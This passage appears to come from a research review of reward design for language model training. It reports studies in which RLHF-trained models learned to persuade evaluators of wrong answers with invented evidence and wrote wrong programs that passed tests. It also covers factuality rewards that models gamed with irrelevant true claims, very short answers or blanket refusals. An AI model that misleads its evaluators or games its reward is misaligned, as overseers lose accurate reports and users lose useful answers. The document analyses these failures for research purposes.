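| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
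| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, answers were correct more often and wrong answers misled people far less often.

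Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the question-answering effect to bugs in the training setup. The reward models never received the story that the question was about, so they could not tell which answer was right. The policy received only the beginning of the story, and in more than 85% of cases that part lacked the information needed to answer the question. Both the policy and the reward models therefore had little information to use except how persuasive an argument sounded.

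Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, used a newer language model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose to more than 70% as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the other question-answering version or the programming experiment. The original team replied that they had withheld the story deliberately, to imitate people who have no time to read a long source.

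That defence is reasonable for some uses, since busy people often judge an answer without looking anything up. The experiment then shows what can happen when a reward comes from judges who lack the evidence. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead.

### A reward for accuracy, term by term

Rewarding accuracy directly avoids the bias towards agreement but creates other problems. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers, using a program that extracts the factual claims from an answer, searches the web for each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. With T for the number of claims and F for the number that the results support, their reward is

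reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero and slightly favours longer answers, so one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, while ten out of ten earn 0.91. The second term rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. For the third term, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model and picks the better one. Chen and colleagues call this term relevance, but it measures the answer's overall quality, so it is close to a reward for approval.

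The weights λ and μ determine how much of one quality can make up for a lack of another. For example, one answer might make ten claims, all supported, and another might make 50, of which 40 are supported. Without the third term, the short answer scores higher at λ = 0.01, by 0.93 to 0.82, but the long answer scores slightly higher at λ = 0.1, by 1.156 to 1.149.

Training with different combinations gave these averages over the six test sets, with GPT-4o choosing between each model's answers and those of the original model:

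| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original model* | | | *45.0%* | *23.5* | *22.1* | *50.0%* |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
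| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised factual precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised the scores on both factual measures but lowered the win rate further. The policy had begun to add true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

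Adding the relevance term to precision raised the policy's win rate to 54.4%, 10.9 points higher than with the first reward. The policy still gained 23.1 points of precision, only 1.6 fewer than with the first reward. Weighting detail heavily brought the win rate back down to 45.7%. Of the 21.4 additional claims per answer, 15.2 (71%) were supported, so they were about as accurate as the rest. The likely problem was again that many of them did not help answer the question.

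No people judged these answers. Chen and colleagues used a different judge and different claim-checking models for testing than for training, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge. But in both training and testing, a claim counted as good whenever the web supported it.

### Easier ways to earn a factual reward

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeats this method and four others with one base model and one set of tests. None substantially improved on the untrained model. The rerun of Chen and colleagues' reward used only a tenth of the original training and changed far fewer weights, so it doesn't refute the published gains. It does show that the comparison depends on whether claims must be relevant to count as supported. On general factual requests, precision was 62.4% for the retrained model and 61.8% for the untrained one. When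 only relevant claims counted, it was 47.1% for the retrained model and 49.1% for the untrained one. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Other rewards credit very short answers or refusals. A method called FAITH trains on questions with short known answers and accepts any reply that appears within the known answer. The resulting model often wrote a single sentence when prompted for a biography. Its answers gave the reader almost no information, averaging 0.4 supported claims, but its precision of 37.4% was the highest of the six models.

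Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for an explicit refusal. If an answer is right with probability q, answering earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 points on average, which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only when q is above two thirds. A policy that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question therefore earns more by refusing every question of that kind. Some training runs did collapse into refusals, although one with initial supervised training and a different learning rate did not.

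The original papers may also have understated the loss of helpfulness. FLAME ranks answers to factual questions by precision and uses an instruction-following reward for the rest. It reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary preference training. The repetition reproduced the gain in factual precision, but the win rate was only 37.7%. Some of that difference could come from the use of substitutes, because the original reward models and judge were not available.

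Claim checking adds its own errors. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one when its search finds no evidence for it. A policy trained on these labels may therefore learn to leave out true but poorly documented facts.

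### Conflicting goals or poor measures

Most of the conflict in these experiments seems to come from the measures. A reward for precision alone credits true but irrelevant claims, and a reward model without access to the source scores a convincing falsehood as a good answer. When Chen and colleagues added a check on overall quality, and when Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing story, accuracy rose without the loss that the original rewards had produced. The rule behind half of OLMo 3's data involved no judgement of individual answers, so the model's increase in sycophancy didn't come from choosing approval over truth either.

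Approval and accuracy would sometimes conflict even if both were measured perfectly. A user who is wrong may prefer to hear agreement, and a labeller who shares the mistake will reward it. When a model has 60% confidence in an answer, it must either risk an error or withhold an answer that is probably right, and people disagree about which they prefer. QwQ's answers contained an average of 27.3 supported claims, compared with 21.9 for Qwen 2.5, so some readers would prefer them despite their lower precision. Better labels can't settle these cases, because the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize errors.

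None of these studies varied a reward model's benchmark profile directly. A team could do so by training the same policy once with a reward model that is strong on Focus and once with one that is strong on Factuality, then comparing how the two resulting policies respond to mistaken users and how many of their claims are true. Malik and colleagues came closest with their PPO runs using Tulu-mix and Skywork-mix reward models, but they measured the outcome as an average over nine tasks. A low Factuality score is therefore a reason to test a policy for false claims and sycophancy after training, but no experiment yet shows how much of either to expect.
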